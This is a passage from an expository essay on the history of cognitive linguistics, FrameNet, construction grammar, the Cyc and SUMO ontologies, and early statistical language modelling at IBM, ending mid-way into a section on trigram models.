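An idealized cognitive model, in Lakoff's sense, is a simplified picture of some part of life that people rely on to understand a word. A dictionary might define *bachelor* as an unmarried adult man. The pope fits that definition, yet hardly anyone would call him a bachelor. Lakoff, building on Fillmore, explained that people understand the word in terms of a society in which men usually marry at around a certain age. Priests aren't expected to marry, so the word fits them badly.

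The word *mother* combines several models: the woman who gives birth, the woman who supplies the egg, the woman who raises the child and the father's wife. Usually they are the same person. When they are not, English speakers talk about *birth mothers*, *genetic mothers*, *adoptive mothers* and *stepmothers*, and no single definition covers them all.

A conceptual metaphor is a standing correspondence between two areas of experience. In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson observed that English speakers talk about spending, saving, wasting and investing time, as if it were money. Because the correspondence is general, a listener can also understand a new expression such as *that meeting bankrupted my morning*.

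A programmer encoding the metaphor of time as money would have to decide how general the metaphor is. People also run out of time, as they run out of flour, so the metaphor may involve any limited supply, with money as a special case. Lakoff and Johnson included both versions. Fillmore had the same difficulty with deep cases, because the analyst had to choose how finely to divide them with little guidance from the theory.

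### Frames and constructions

A frame is a type of situation together with the roles in it. Fillmore's best-known example is the commercial transaction, which has a buyer, a seller, goods and money. Understanding *sell* requires knowing about all four, although most sentences with the word mention only some of them.

| Example | Subject | Object | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kim bought the book* | Buyer | Goods | Seller, Money |
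| *Sascha sold the books* | Seller | Goods | Buyer, Money |
| *Kim paid ten dollars* | Buyer | Money | Seller, Goods |
| *The book cost ten dollars* | Goods | Money | Buyer, Seller |

These roles belong to one kind of situation, so the definition of Buyer does not have to cover janitors who open doors. That solves the problem with deep cases, but somebody now has to write a set of roles for every kind of situation. Some situations require a lot of background knowledge. *Alimony*, another of Fillmore's examples, makes sense only to people who know about marriage, law and money.

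A construction is a form paired with a meaning or function. Words, idioms and patterns with open slots are all constructions. Goldberg's *Usage-based constructionist approaches and Large Language Models* (2024) discusses the sentence *she sneezed the foam off the cappuccino*. *Sneeze* normally takes no object and doesn't describe moving anything. The meaning that she made the foam move comes from the pattern of subject, verb, object and direction. A grammar that takes such meanings only from its dictionary would need an extra entry for *sneeze*, and another for *cough*.

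### One sentence in FrameNet

In 1997 Fillmore started FrameNet, a project in Berkeley to describe the frames of English and the words that evoke them. For each frame, researchers use their intuition to propose a definition, a set of roles and a group of words. They then examine dozens or hundreds of sentences from large corpora and revise the proposal. Other researchers annotate examples.

Boas and colleagues illustrate the result with a sentence about the US Supreme Court, *Biden replaced Breyer with Jackson*. Its analysis involves these steps:

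1. **Choose a word.** Here it is *replaced*. In continuous text, annotators typically analyse between two and ten words per sentence.
2. **Choose the frame.** *Replace* can also mean "put back", as in *she replaced the lid*, so the annotator has to understand the sentence before choosing the frame called Replacing.
3. **Assign the roles.** Biden is the Agent, Breyer is Old and Jackson is New. Word order does not settle this, because in *Jackson replaced Breyer* the subject is the newcomer. A reader who did not know that Biden was president could take *Biden replaced Breyer* the same way.
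4. **Record what is missing.** *Breyer was replaced* has no Agent, and the annotator notes the gap. The Agent is missing from 37 of FrameNet's 95 annotated examples for this verb.
5. **Label the grammar.** *Biden* is a noun phrase outside the verb phrase, *Breyer* is the object, and *with Jackson* is a prepositional phrase. A parser could do most of this.
6. **Collect the patterns.** A program extracts them from the annotations. For *replace* it lists 12 combinations of roles, in 37 grammatical forms.

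Steps 2 to 4 need human judgement, and so did the earlier decision to treat Replacing as a frame with these roles. Programs can learn to imitate these judgements, but they need annotated sentences to learn from.

FrameNet now has 1,224 frames, 149 of which have no words and only connect other frames. *Exploring In-Context Learning for Frame-Semantic Parsing* (2025) reports more than 13,600 lexical units, each a word in one of its senses. FrameNet's annotators have marked over 200,000 examples by hand. Release 1.3, from the mid-2000s, had 795 frames and 10,195 lexical units, so the number of lexical units has grown by only about a third since then.

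In 2005 Patrick Hanks and James Pustejovsky pointed out that FrameNet had two senses of *spoil*, one for rotting meat and one for *spoiling for a fight*, which together made up less than 3 per cent of the verb's uses in a large British corpus. It had no sense for spoiling a child or spoiling an event. Boas and colleagues reply that this is like criticising an unfinished dictionary for having reached only the letter *m*. The comparison is a little generous, since lexicographers at *m* know roughly how much is left, while nobody knows how many frames English needs. Boas and colleagues do concede that FrameNet's progress is harder to gauge.

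Programs trained on FrameNet are limited by what it leaves out. *FrameNet Semantic Role Classification by Analogy* (2026) reports that performance fell by about 7 per cent on some 2,000 test items whose roles did not occur in the data used for development.

*Can LLMs Extract Frame-Semantic Arguments?* (2025) reports that large language models, including GPT-4o and others of up to 78 billion parameters, also struggled with the task when given only instructions or a few examples. But people who use *replace* correctly every day could not list FrameNet's roles either. *FrameBench* (2026) therefore tests whether a model can distinguish the different events that one verb describes in different contexts, instead of asking for labels. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), a commentary by the psychologist Gary Lupyan, similarly points out that children speak well long before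 they can analyse a sentence's grammar.

### Writing down constructions

In 2007 Fillmore received $100,000 for a pilot catalogue of English constructions. He and two graduate students defined and annotated 75 constructions. The English Resource Grammar, which belongs to a different tradition, now has 300 constructions.

Embodied Construction Grammar was a more ambitious attempt to make a computer understand sentences. Benjamin Bergen and Nancy Chang developed it in the early 2000s with Jerome Feldman's group in Berkeley. Each construction links a form to schemas, which are structured descriptions of basic bodily experience. The container schema has an inside and an outside, and the path schema has a start and an end. The construction for *into* combines them, so that the path starts outside the container and ends inside. Given *Anna walked into the kitchen*, a program assembles the schemas,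 simulates the walk and infers that Anna is now in the kitchen.

The group applied similar simulations to metaphors in economic news, where calling an economy "stumbling" implies that it may fall. These simulations show how a metaphor can support an inference, which a list of metaphors alone cannot do. But people had to write the schemas and most of the constructions, and the grammars remained small.

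### How top-down the school was

Saba's description fits Embodied Construction Grammar fairly well, because the grammar's builders started from a theory about the body and wrote schemas to match. It also fits Lakoff to some extent, because nobody observes the model behind *bachelor* directly, and an analyst posits it to account for the examples. But Lakoff started from the examples, and it is hard to name a general principle from which he derived the model.

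FrameNet fits less well. Its researchers begin with intuition, as Hanks and Pustejovsky complained, but they check every frame against a corpus and usually look for more general frames only after describing specific ones. They do not claim to have built a formal ontology. FrameNet works largely from examples and stores its knowledge as symbols, which is the combination Saba recommends. It grew slowly because people had to do the reading, so working bottom-up was not enough to make it grow quickly.

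The usage-based branch is bottom-up in a stronger sense, because it holds that speakers themselves build their grammar from the expressions they hear. Langacker introduced the term *usage-based* in the 1980s. The linguist Joan Bybee found that people shorten *don't* much more in *I don't know* than in rarer phrases, which suggests that they store the whole expression. The psychologist Michael Tomasello kept a diary of his daughter's early speech and found that she used *cut* in only one simple pattern while she was using *draw* in several. If she had learned a general rule for verbs and objects, she should have used both verbs in the same patterns.

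Goldberg describes a construction as a cluster of imperfect memories that overlap in form, function and context. *Give* accounts for about half of all uses of the pattern in *she gave him a cake*, and the pattern takes on the verb's meaning of transfer. This would explain why *she baked him a cake* implies that she meant him to have it.

Such knowledge can be very specific. In a billion-word corpus of American English, *a guess* follows the verb *hazard* 49 per cent of the time. When Goldberg asked 20 people to continue *I can't try to hazard*, about half of them wrote *a guess*. Language models are trained on much the same task of continuing a text.

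Goldberg also disagrees with Saba about symbolic formalisms, which she distrusts because strict definitions keep failing. One linguist defined *drink* as causing liquid to move into one's mouth, which makes gargling a kind of drinking. A longer definition could exclude gargling, so the example does not prove that symbolic definitions cannot work. But if Goldberg is right, the symbolic form of the knowledge was part of the problem, and Saba is wrong to conclude that only the direction, bottom-up or top-down, mattered.

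### Two readings of language models

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, call language models a proof of concept for usage-based theories, which had been too hard to formalise for anyone to use them to generate or process sentences. This is a difficulty for Saba, because a bottom-up theory of language existed for decades without producing a program that could hold a conversation.

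A language model can also represent a phrase both as the product of rules and as a stored unit. *Green tea*, for example, is partly a combination of *green* and *tea* and partly an expression that people learn whole. Goldberg had privately doubted that a program trained only on text could pass for a human, but she changed her mind after ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

*Not-So-Strange Love* (2026), a commentary by the linguist Thomas McCoy, disputes the inference. A network may have learned the kind of formal structures that generative linguists propose, so its success alone does not favour either school. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald accept that this is possible and worth testing, but argue that a researcher who worked on neural networks in the 1980s could look at today's models and say "I knew it could work", while a generative linguist could not. Their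 argument is reasonable as a judgement on which research programme predicted the success, but McCoy's question of what the networks have learned remains open.

Some usage-based linguists do not want credit for the success of language models. In *No usage-based linguistics without language use*, Bunzeck, Zarrieß and colleagues (2026) object that a text-only model has no one to talk to and nothing to achieve. Children work out what words mean by following other people's attention and guessing their intentions. The paper cites a 2019 comparison of Finnish and Polish children with a computer model. The "you" form of verbs was very common in the input to both, and the model learned it long before the "I" form. The children produced the "I" form earlier and more accurately, presumably because they wanted to talk about themselves. The computer model was not a large language model, but the result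 shows that frequency alone can predict the wrong order.

Capone and Lenci (2026), in *On the relationship between theoretical and empirical research in linguistics*, compare language models with aeroplanes, which taught physicists about flight because they actually fly. In their view, language connects forms with meanings, so a model that has only forms does not do the same thing.

Nissim (2026), in *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About*, doubts that the training text is always real usage. Several Italian models started from Meta's Llama family. About 0.11 per cent of Llama 2's original training text was Italian. The Italian models then learned from instructions that GPT-3.5 had translated from English. In one of these instructions, an English anagram was no longer an anagram in Italian.

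Futrell and Mahowald concede much of the point about interaction and expect AI agents, which have tasks to complete and users to help, to supply some of what is missing. The evidence so far is mixed. Bunzeck and colleagues report that, in most experiments, giving small models communicative goals has lowered their scores on language tests. But Goldberg credits much of ChatGPT's success to the training that taught it to be helpful. She cites a comparison in which human judges preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters and this training to a model with 175 billion parameters and no such training. The judges were rating answers to requests, however, so the comparison offers little evidence of how either model learned grammar.

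Linguists who object that interaction is essential to language also have to explain how programs came to write fluent sentences without it. One answer is that the people who wrote the training text had bodies and purposes, and that a model can recover some of the effects of these from enough text. Children cannot be learning that way, because they hear far fewer words than the 300 billion that Goldberg gives for ChatGPT's training text.

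## Ontologies of common sense: Cyc and SUMO

FrameNet records that a replacement involves an agent, something old and something new, but not that people usually replace things that have broken, or that a judge can retire and a lid cannot. In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to write down this sort of knowledge about the world, which speakers take for granted, in a form that a program could use. He called the project Cyc, after the middle of *encyclopedia*, and worked on it until he died in 2023.

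### Why expert systems failed outside their subject

The best-known AI programs of the early 1980s were expert systems, which applied rules obtained from specialists to tasks such as diagnosing infections. They did well within their specialism but could fail absurdly just outside it. Lenat liked to tell the story of a skin-disease program that diagnosed his rusty car with measles after he told it about the reddish spots. *Common Sense Reasoning* (2006), a paper by Cyc's developers, blames this brittleness on missing rules that no dermatologist would think to mention, such as "Wet metal may rust" and "Inanimate objects don't get diseases".

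*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) examines a rule that a doctor might give such a program: if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have x?" and the patient answers yes, then the patient has x. The rule looks sensible to people because they know what doctors, patients and interviews are. To the program these words are only labels, and the rule could just as well be written "if F083(A, B, C) gives D, then F002(B, C) is true". The rule fails when a patient lies, for example about a family history of insanity. The builder can add exceptions for insanity and illegal drugs, but will probably forget something.

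Lenat's team wanted Cyc itself to work out the exceptions to the rule about symptoms, so that whoever wrote the rule would not have to think about lying patients. An interview is a kind of questioning, and questioning is a kind of communication. The knowledge base would state that communication works only if the listener can understand the speaker and the speaker wants to communicate, and that answering from memory requires an accurate memory. By negating these conditions, the program could derive six ways for the rule to fail. For example, the patient may have misunderstood the question, misremembered the answer, or preferred not to tell the truth.

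Lenat's earlier work gave him another reason. His doctoral project, a program called AM, started in 1976 with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules of thumb. It arrived at prime numbers and then ran out of interesting things to find. Wolfram (2023) points out in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that a computer can easily generate endless true theorems from axioms, but it is much less clear which of them mathematicians will find interesting. Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could also invent new rules of thumb, but it stalled too. He concluded that learning happens at the edge of what one already knows, so a program that starts out knowing almost nothing will not learn much.

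### Priming the pump

The plan for Cyc was to write down enough knowledge by hand for the program to learn the rest by reading, which Lenat compared to priming a pump. He thought this was the only way to start, because a program cannot learn from books until it knows enough to understand them. In *the box is in the pen*, the pen has to be an enclosure, while in *the pen is in the box* it is probably something to write with. To tell the difference, a program needs to know how big pens and boxes usually are. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, used these sentences and argued that statistics on which words occur together would not settle such questions. Language models trained on text now handle sentences like these, so he was wrong about statistics in general, though probably right about the word counts of 1995.

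Cyc began at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, with funding for ten years. The first plan was to work through a one-volume desk encyclopedia. For each article, the team would:

1. encode what the article states;
2. move each fact up to the most general concept for which it holds;
3. add whatever the writer assumed that readers already knew;
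4. add whatever readers need to get from one sentence to the next;
5. ask questions that a reader of the article could answer, and fill the gaps that turned up.

The first article they tried described coke, the fuel, as hard, grey and porous. Step 3 produced, for example, the fact that each half of a broken piece of coke is still coke. Lenat later made the same point with peanut butter, and noted that half a table is not a table. The team also had to add some economics, because nobody would make coke from coal unless coke was worth more. Step 2 could save a great deal of work. Almost everything in the entry for irrigation was true of transporting things in general, and once the team had moved it to that more general entry, they quickly added the entries for evaporation, clouds and rain.

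Lenat and colleagues chose 400 articles of different kinds for this treatment. They planned for ten to fifty people with less training to enter the other 30,000 from 1988 to 1993 by copying and editing existing entries, for example turning the entry for pewter into one for Britannia metal. In 1985, each new article required dozens of new common-sense concepts. The team guessed that after a few thousand articles, they would need only one new concept for every ten articles.

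By 1990, Cyc's developers had changed their minds about the encyclopedia and decided to encode what encyclopedias leave out because everybody knows it, according to Liu's *Yuxi on the Wired* (2025). Liu's long and critical history draws on Lenat's papers, talks and interviews.

Saba lists Cyc among the top-down efforts, but this work doesn't look much like deriving facts from general principles. Lenat's team started from an article, or from their own sense of what a reader must know, and generalised from there. Lenat made fun of researchers who hoped for "Maxwell's equations of thought" and accused them of physics envy. In terms of the three contrasts in the first section, people wrote down Cyc's knowledge in symbols, but to a large extent the examples came first. Lenat would have agreed with Saba that nobody had established the principles of common sense, but he did not think he needed them.

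### What Wellington had to know

Lenat often explained the project with a pair of sentences: *Napoleon died in 1821. Wellington was greatly saddened.* The 1985 version, which came from the AI pioneer John McCarthy, has Napoleon dying on St. Helena instead. Readers assume that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard about the death, although neither sentence mentions it. Lenat and colleagues listed the knowledge behind this assumption:

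- people react to an event only if they are aware of it and some feature of it interests them;
- to be aware of an event, a person must be alive and must witness it or hear of it;
- nobody can be in two places at once;
- a person lives for a single unbroken period;
- news of what famous people do, including dying, spreads widely;
- such news is especially likely to reach other important people of the time;
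- it is also especially likely to reach anyone with a close relationship to the famous person, and enemies count;
- Wellington and Napoleon were important contemporaries and bitter enemies;
- European countries had been in regular communication for centuries.

If Wellington was saddened by the death, he knew about it, so he was still alive. If he was in Europe at the time, he was not on St. Helena, so he did not see it happen, and somebody must have told him.

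The team then asked why anybody would have told Wellington. If Napoleon's barber had died that day, nobody would expect Wellington to hear of it. People passed on news of Napoleon because their listeners were curious and because telling it made them feel important. To represent this, the team drew up a tree of human motives, with self-preservation, the preservation of the species and emotional well-being at the top. They called the tree incomplete and naive.

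These facts explain how Wellington got the news, but not why the death of a bitter enemy saddened him. Explaining that would take further knowledge, perhaps about how old rivals come to respect each other. Any adult could supply most of the items on the list, and none of them is a deep principle. But there are a great many of them, and a reader uses them without noticing.

### CycL and its rules

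At first, each concept in Cyc had something like a form, with boxes for colour, hardness, ingredients and so on. Lenat found this awkward for statements about three things at once, such as *Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio*, and for statements about what somebody believes or wants. Around 1990 the team moved to CycL, a language based on formal logic, and re-entered Cyc's knowledge in it by hand.

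One of Lenat's favourite rules, which he quoted in a column for Cognitive World, is that if you own something, you own all its parts. In logic it becomes

∀p ∀x ∀y ((owns(p, x) ∧ partOf(y, x)) → owns(p, y))

or "for any p, x and y, if p owns x and y is part of x, then p owns y". CycL puts the connecting words first and marks variables with a question mark. In a slightly simplified form, the same rule is

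`(implies (and (owns ?P ?X) (partOf ?Y ?X)) (owns ?P ?Y))`

If the program has the facts that Anna owns a car and that an engine is part of that car, it can substitute Anna for ?P, the car for ?X and the engine for ?Y, and conclude that Anna owns the engine. It can also print these steps when asked for a reason.

The rule has exceptions, since an airline may own an aircraft and lease the engines. Most assertions in Cyc are therefore true only by default, and the program weighs arguments for and against a conclusion. At first each assertion also had a number for its certainty, but the team gave this up because they did not know the right numbers. Lenat had seen builders of expert systems adjust the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule override another. The Cyc team instead wrote statements such as "assertion A is less likely than assertion B", except where real statistics existed.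 A program that learns from a corpus avoids this problem because it gets its numbers by counting.

Cyc's builders could sometimes borrow a good theory, such as the philosopher Donald Davidson's proposal to treat an event as a thing in its own right. If *John gave Mary a book* is represented as a relation between John, Mary and the book, there is nowhere to add that it happened last August, or in the library. Cyc instead gives a particular act of giving its own name, and separate assertions state who gave, who received, what the gift was, and any details added later.

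### Keeping contradictions apart

A person can usually see other people's noses but not their hearts. However, a surgeon can see a patient's heart during heart surgery, and nobody can see either in total darkness. If all these statements were stored together, they would contradict each other, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. With dozens of people entering a million assertions, contradictions were certain to occur.

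Cyc's solution was to divide the assertions into contexts, later called microtheories. The assertions in each microtheory depend on the same assumptions. One microtheory might assume that the lights are on and everyone is reasonably healthy, while another might describe a story with vampires in it. To use an assertion from one context in another, the program must also carry over any assumptions that the two contexts do not share. In Liu's example, Jesus is the son of God in the microtheory for Christianity, and God has no son in the one for Islam. Both can inherit assertions about Abraham from a more general microtheory, so nobody has to enter these twice.

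Cyc's hierarchy of microtheories became unwieldy. By 2010 it contained more than 20,000, some of them 50 levels down, and a trained person could need several minutes to decide where a new assertion belonged.

Microtheories also let the team avoid some old philosophical questions. Lenat used several partial theories of time, causality and substance, each in its own context, rather than looking for one correct theory of each. He was similarly relaxed about the concepts at the top of the hierarchy, starting with *Thing*. At a conference in Tokyo in 1986, his group saw a Japanese ontology that first divided things into those with souls and those without. Large trees had souls and small trees did not, so the Japanese team had to write twice that trees need water and sunlight, which Lenat thought was "No big deal". If he was right, a poor choice of general principles makes an ontology longer but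 not useless, which is hard to reconcile with Saba's view that such projects failed because general principles were missing.

### A thousand small reasoners

To answer a question, Cyc has to find assertions that lead to the answer. If 100 assertions could be relevant at each step, there are 100⁵, or ten billion, possible chains of five steps. A general reasoner can in principle try them all, but this would take too long to be useful.

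The team therefore wrote specialised modules that each deal quickly with one kind of problem. One module might handle categories that exclude each other. If nothing can be both a plant and an animal, and dogs are animals, it can immediately reject the claim that Rex the dog is a plant, without searching everything else in the knowledge base about dogs. Cyc had two specialised representations in 1986, 20 by 1990 and eventually more than 1,100, each with its own reasoner. The modules share intermediate results through a common workspace called a blackboard. When no specialist could make progress, the general reasoner took over. By 2007 the developers had noticed that Cyc ran faster without the general reasoner, and in 2010 they turned that reasoner off.

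Cyc may fail to derive a conclusion that follows from its own assertions. Lenat accepted this early on to gain speed and a language in which people could write almost anything.

### Forecasts and costs

Lenat made many forecasts over the years, and Liu collected a number of them.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 1993, with about 150 person-years of data entry | The team changed the plan by 1990 |
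| 1986 | At least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years to complete Cyc, probably twice that | About 2,000 person-years and 30 million assertions, without learning on its own |
| 1990 | Enough knowledge by 1995 to learn by reading | In 1995 Lenat still hoped for this within ten years |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007 | About 30 million by 2022 |

Lenat and colleagues arrived at 150 person-years by assuming that one person could enter a paragraph a day. Most of the 30,000 articles were one paragraph long, so entering them would take 150 years at about 200 working days a year. This estimate covered only data entry. It left out the first 400 articles and the first half of the common-sense knowledge, which the researchers planned to do themselves at a much slower pace. Comparing 150 with the eventual 2,000 therefore overstates Lenat's error. His 1986 forecast of the effort was close to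 correct, but he was badly wrong about how much knowledge was needed and what the program would be able to do with it.

Liu puts Cyc's total cost at about $200 million, or roughly $6.70 for each of its 30 million assertions. The work took 2,000 person-years, which at 2,000 hours a year is four million hours, or eight minutes per assertion. An early estimate was 80 minutes per rule, including the time to get the knowledge from a person and test it. At that rate, 30 million assertions would have taken 20,000 person-years.

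A likely explanation for this tenfold difference is that many assertions are as simple as "Surgeons are doctors", while the 80 minutes applied to proper rules. It is less likely that Cyc's existing knowledge was making it easier to add more, as Lenat had hoped, because most of the difference had already appeared by 1995, when 100 person-years of work had produced about a million assertions, or one every 12 minutes. Liu does find that the cost per assertion fell from about $5 between 1990 and 2010 to $0.70 after 2015, but suspects that later additions were often business rules that a customer had already written down. The overall average is higher than both figures, so the estimates must be rough.

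The number of assertions is a poor measure of knowledge. Cyc had about a thousand occupations in 1995, and Lenat explained that it used a single general rule that two occupations are usually unrelated unless one is a kind of the other. Without this rule, the team could have added another million assertions, such as "Surgeons are rarely masons", without giving the program any more knowledge.

### Reading was the hard part

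Lenat called the project essentially done in 2016, and MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc was ready for commercial use. Cyc still could not learn by reading, because a program that translates English into CycL must decide which of several meanings the writer intended. Translating CycL into rather wooden English had been easy since about 2000, because a program can do it by following fixed patterns.

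Cyc's most thorough parser combined a hand-written grammar, based on one of Chomsky's theories from the 1980s, with Montague's method of translating sentences into logic. Faster methods looked for keywords or for patterns such as *the heart of* followed by a city's name, which they translated as the centre of that city. In 1994 Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha reported that the grammar could handle about 75 per cent of the sentences in a typical issue of *USA Today*'s news stories. In 2006 a system searched for new facts and checked them against Cyc, and human reviewers judged about half of the sentences it produced to be correct.

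Because half of the results were wrong, people had to check every one, so the process never became automatic. In 2023, when Lenat and the psychologist Gary Marcus proposed combining Cyc with language models, people were still checking every new axiom by hand.

It is hard to tell whether more common sense would have fixed Cyc's problems with reading. Lenat expected Cyc to start learning once it had one million assertions, and later ten million, but it passed both totals. The original theory could still be true if the threshold is higher, but then no result so far could count against it.

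Even a knowledge base of this size can lack something obvious. Early in the project, Cyc inferred that a bronze statue remains a statue after it has melted. Its builders had entered the fact that bronze is still bronze when liquid but had not thought to add that a statue needs to keep its shape. Cyc also inferred that all human beings were friends of Lenat, because everybody it had information about was.

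### What customers got

Lenat moved the project into a company, Cycorp, at the end of 1994. The company reportedly made a profit for decades with 50 to 200 employees, which few AI firms of its age have done. At first about half its income came from the US government, but later it relied on private customers.

The best documented application was at the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, from about 2007. A researcher could ask for patients who had received a particular kind of artificial heart valve. Cyc suggested pieces of a formal query, and the researcher picked the right ones. Cyc then combined them, searched the hospital's records and could show the reasoning behind each answer. According to Lenat, this required 120,000 new assertions, but 95 per cent of the assertions Cyc used to answer queries were already in its knowledge base. If the figure is accurate, general knowledge did carry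 over to a new subject, as intended. But the researcher still had to choose among Cyc's interpretations, so a person was still doing the hard part of understanding English.

Another project, a database on terrorism, held more than 200,000 assertions about some 2,000 people, 700 groups and 6,500 attacks. An intelligence specialist with a little training could add up to 100 assertions an hour by filling in forms.

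Common sense was also useful for finding mistakes in data. A prototype that Lenat described in 1995 looked for employees who had apparently started work before they were born or were their own emergency contacts. An ordinary program can make such checks only if a programmer has thought of each one.

Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) presents explicit reasoning as an advantage over machine learning, which it describes as unable to explain its results. One strength of Cyc's explanations is that a user can inspect each assertion and find the one that is wrong. However, the explanations are good only if Cyc actually used those assertions to reach its answer. Liu quotes anonymous online posts by former employees claiming that programmers sometimes coded a solution by hand so that a demonstration would work the next day, but calls these accounts unverified.

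Outsiders have had very little other evidence by which to judge Cyc. Cycorp never published results on the standard public tests of language understanding, and it withdrew its free version, OpenCyc, in 2017. In 2015 the computer scientist Ernest Davis and Marcus, both sympathetic to symbolic AI, could find no systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. A year later Davis wrote that most people would struggle to name anything interesting that anyone had done with it. Liu goes further and regards the known commercial uses as ordinary expert systems and database work. That is plausible, but Cycorp keeps its customers' projects secret, so outsiders could not easily tell if it had something better.

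The goal still has supporters. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus thinks that somebody has to finish Lenat's attempt to make machines represent and reason about common sense, though he does not expect anyone to replace a language model with Cyc. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025), which has more than thirty authors, likewise describes a comprehensive knowledge resource like Cyc as a persistent goal in the field.

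### SUMO, an ontology that anyone can inspect

In 2000 Ian Niles and Adam Pease began the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology, or SUMO, with the much smaller aim of giving databases and programs built by different people a shared set of definitions. If one company's records have *clients* and another's have *customers*, a program can combine the records once both words are linked to the same term in an ontology. SUMO was never meant to produce general intelligence, so it would be unfair to count the lack of it as a failure.

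*Merged* refers to how Niles and Pease built SUMO, by combining existing ontologies, including one by John Sowa, who is also on Saba's list. *Suggested* refers to a working group of the IEEE, an international engineering association, that included Cycorp and was trying to agree on a standard. According to Liu, the group petered out in 2003, and the IEEE never adopted a standard upper ontology. This is good evidence for the version of Saba's third premise in which researchers could not agree on general principles, although Niles and Pease still built an ontology and other people used it.

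SUMO has three levels. The upper level contains the most general terms. Everything is an Entity, which is either Physical or Abstract, and everything Physical is either an Object or a Process. The middle level links these terms to the third level, which consists of specialised ontologies for subjects such as finance, food, hotels, weather, viruses and the world's airports. A hotel is a building and a building is an object, so every upper-level statement about objects also applies to hotels.

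SUMO is also linked to English through WordNet, a large electronic dictionary from Princeton that groups words by meaning. According to its home page, SUMO is the only formal ontology linked to all of WordNet. WordNet distinguishes well over 100,000 meanings, many times the number of terms in SUMO, so most meanings have to be linked to a more general term. A program that looks up a rare beetle may find only that it is an insect, along with the axioms that apply to insects, and nothing that distinguishes it from other insects.

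Because SUMO is public, outsiders can test it with theorem provers, programs that search for formal proofs. Suppose one axiom states that nothing is both a plant and an animal, but one person has entered coral as a plant and another has entered it as an animal. A prover can derive a contradiction from these statements, and from that contradiction it can prove any statement, true or false. The steps in the proof also show the developers where to look for the mistake. If a prover finds no contradiction overnight, there may still be one that a longer search would find.

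In 2012 Javier Álvez, Paqui Lucio and German Rigau published Adimen-SUMO, a version of SUMO that they had reworked for this purpose. They translated about 88 per cent of SUMO's axioms into first-order logic, which most provers use, and repaired several significant design flaws that they found in an ontology people had been using for over ten years. A human reader can easily miss a contradiction between axioms in different files. Cyc's proprietary assertions have never been open to this kind of outside check.

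On 21 May 2026, SUMO contained 15,784 terms and 218,952 axioms, according to Articulate Software (2026), which maintains its tools. (The home page lists about 25,000 terms and 80,000 axioms, presumably from an older count of a different set of files.) Only 7,575 of the axioms, or 3.5 per cent, are rules. Nearly all the others are single facts, such as that one category belongs to another. Of the rules, 2,022 go beyond first-order logic, often because they concern what somebody knows, what ought to happen or when something is true, and standard provers cannot use them without some translation. Overall, SUMO has about one rule for every two terms. That may be enough for matching up databases, but Lenat's team needed seven generalisations just to explain how Wellington heard the news.

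## How language models learn from text, from word counts to transformers

In 1972, twelve years before Lenat began Cyc, IBM set up a research group to make computers transcribe speech. The company feared that people might one day have no use for faster computers, and speech recognition was expected to need a great deal of computing. Frederick Jelinek, an engineer on leave from Cornell University, took charge at the end of that summer. Jelinek recalled in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009) that as a student at MIT he had sat in on Chomsky's lectures and wanted to switch to linguistics, but his adviser insisted he first finish his doctorate in information theory.

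Information theory is the mathematics of sending messages, and the IBM group used it to state the problem. A speaker has a string of words W in mind. The mouth, the air and the microphone turn it into a signal A, which is never quite the same twice. Information theorists call this a noisy channel. The computer receives only A and has to find the words that most probably lie behind it:

Ŵ = arg max P(W | A) = arg max P(A | W) P(W)

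Here "arg max" means the W that makes the expression after it as large as possible. The second expression comes from Bayes' rule, P(W | A) = P(A | W) P(W) / P(A). The signal A is the same for every candidate W, so dividing by P(A) doesn't change which W gives the largest value.

P(A | W) is the acoustic model, which estimates how likely the words are to produce that sound. P(W) is the language model, which estimates how likely people are to say those words. The IBM group coined both terms. *Recognize speech* sounds much like *wreck a nice beach*. Suppose *wreck a nice beach* fits a recording twice as well, but people say *recognize speech* a hundred times as often. The product of the two probabilities is then 50 times higher for *recognize speech*.

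### The little grammar

At first the group avoided the problem of estimating P(W) by inventing its own language. A small finite-state grammar produced sentences such as "Each distant town disturbed the telephone during the purpose", and people read them aloud in a soundproof room. The group knew the exact probability of every sentence because it had built the grammar.

Around 1978 the group began working with real sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, for which nobody knew P(W). Jelinek and his colleagues thought the right approach should involve English grammar. Stan Petrick, one of three linguists on loan to the group, had told them: "Don't worry, I will just make a little grammar." He never did, and the phrase became a standing joke. John Cocke, a computer designer at IBM, suggested predicting each word from the two before it, and the group used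 this trigram model instead of a grammar.

So the trigram model began as a stopgap. The group remained "sure" (the ironic quotation marks are Jelinek's) that a more grammatical model would do better. Adding the parts of speech of the preceding words did not help. Decision trees, which group similar contexts, helped too little to justify the added complexity. In 1987 the group paid the University of Lancaster to draw parse trees for a large number of English sentences, so that a program could extract a grammar from them. The group wanted quantity more than quality, and preferred intelligent native speakers to linguists as annotators because it expected the native speakers' mistakes to cancel out.

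This history is only weak evidence for Saba's account. Nobody at IBM wrote the grammar, so its failure there does not show that English lacks the principles for one. Other groups used hand-written rules for speech in the 1970s, in a project funded by the US defence research agency ARPA. Jelinek thought that Dragon, a statistical system, was clearly the best to come out of the project. He was hardly neutral, though, since he later hired the two students who had built it.

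Many people know Jelinek for saying that his group's speech recognition program improved whenever he fired a linguist, a remark one reader repeats in a comment on Language Log's *Obituary for Fred Jelinek at Computational Linguistics* (2010). The linguist Mark Liberman, who wrote the obituary, adds that Jelinek's favourite word for trigram and similar models was "moronic". Liberman thinks Jelinek meant this as a challenge to himself and others to do better, and that he found doing better hard.

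### Trigrams, smoothing and perplexity

For a string of words w₁, w₂, … wₖ, the trigram approximation is

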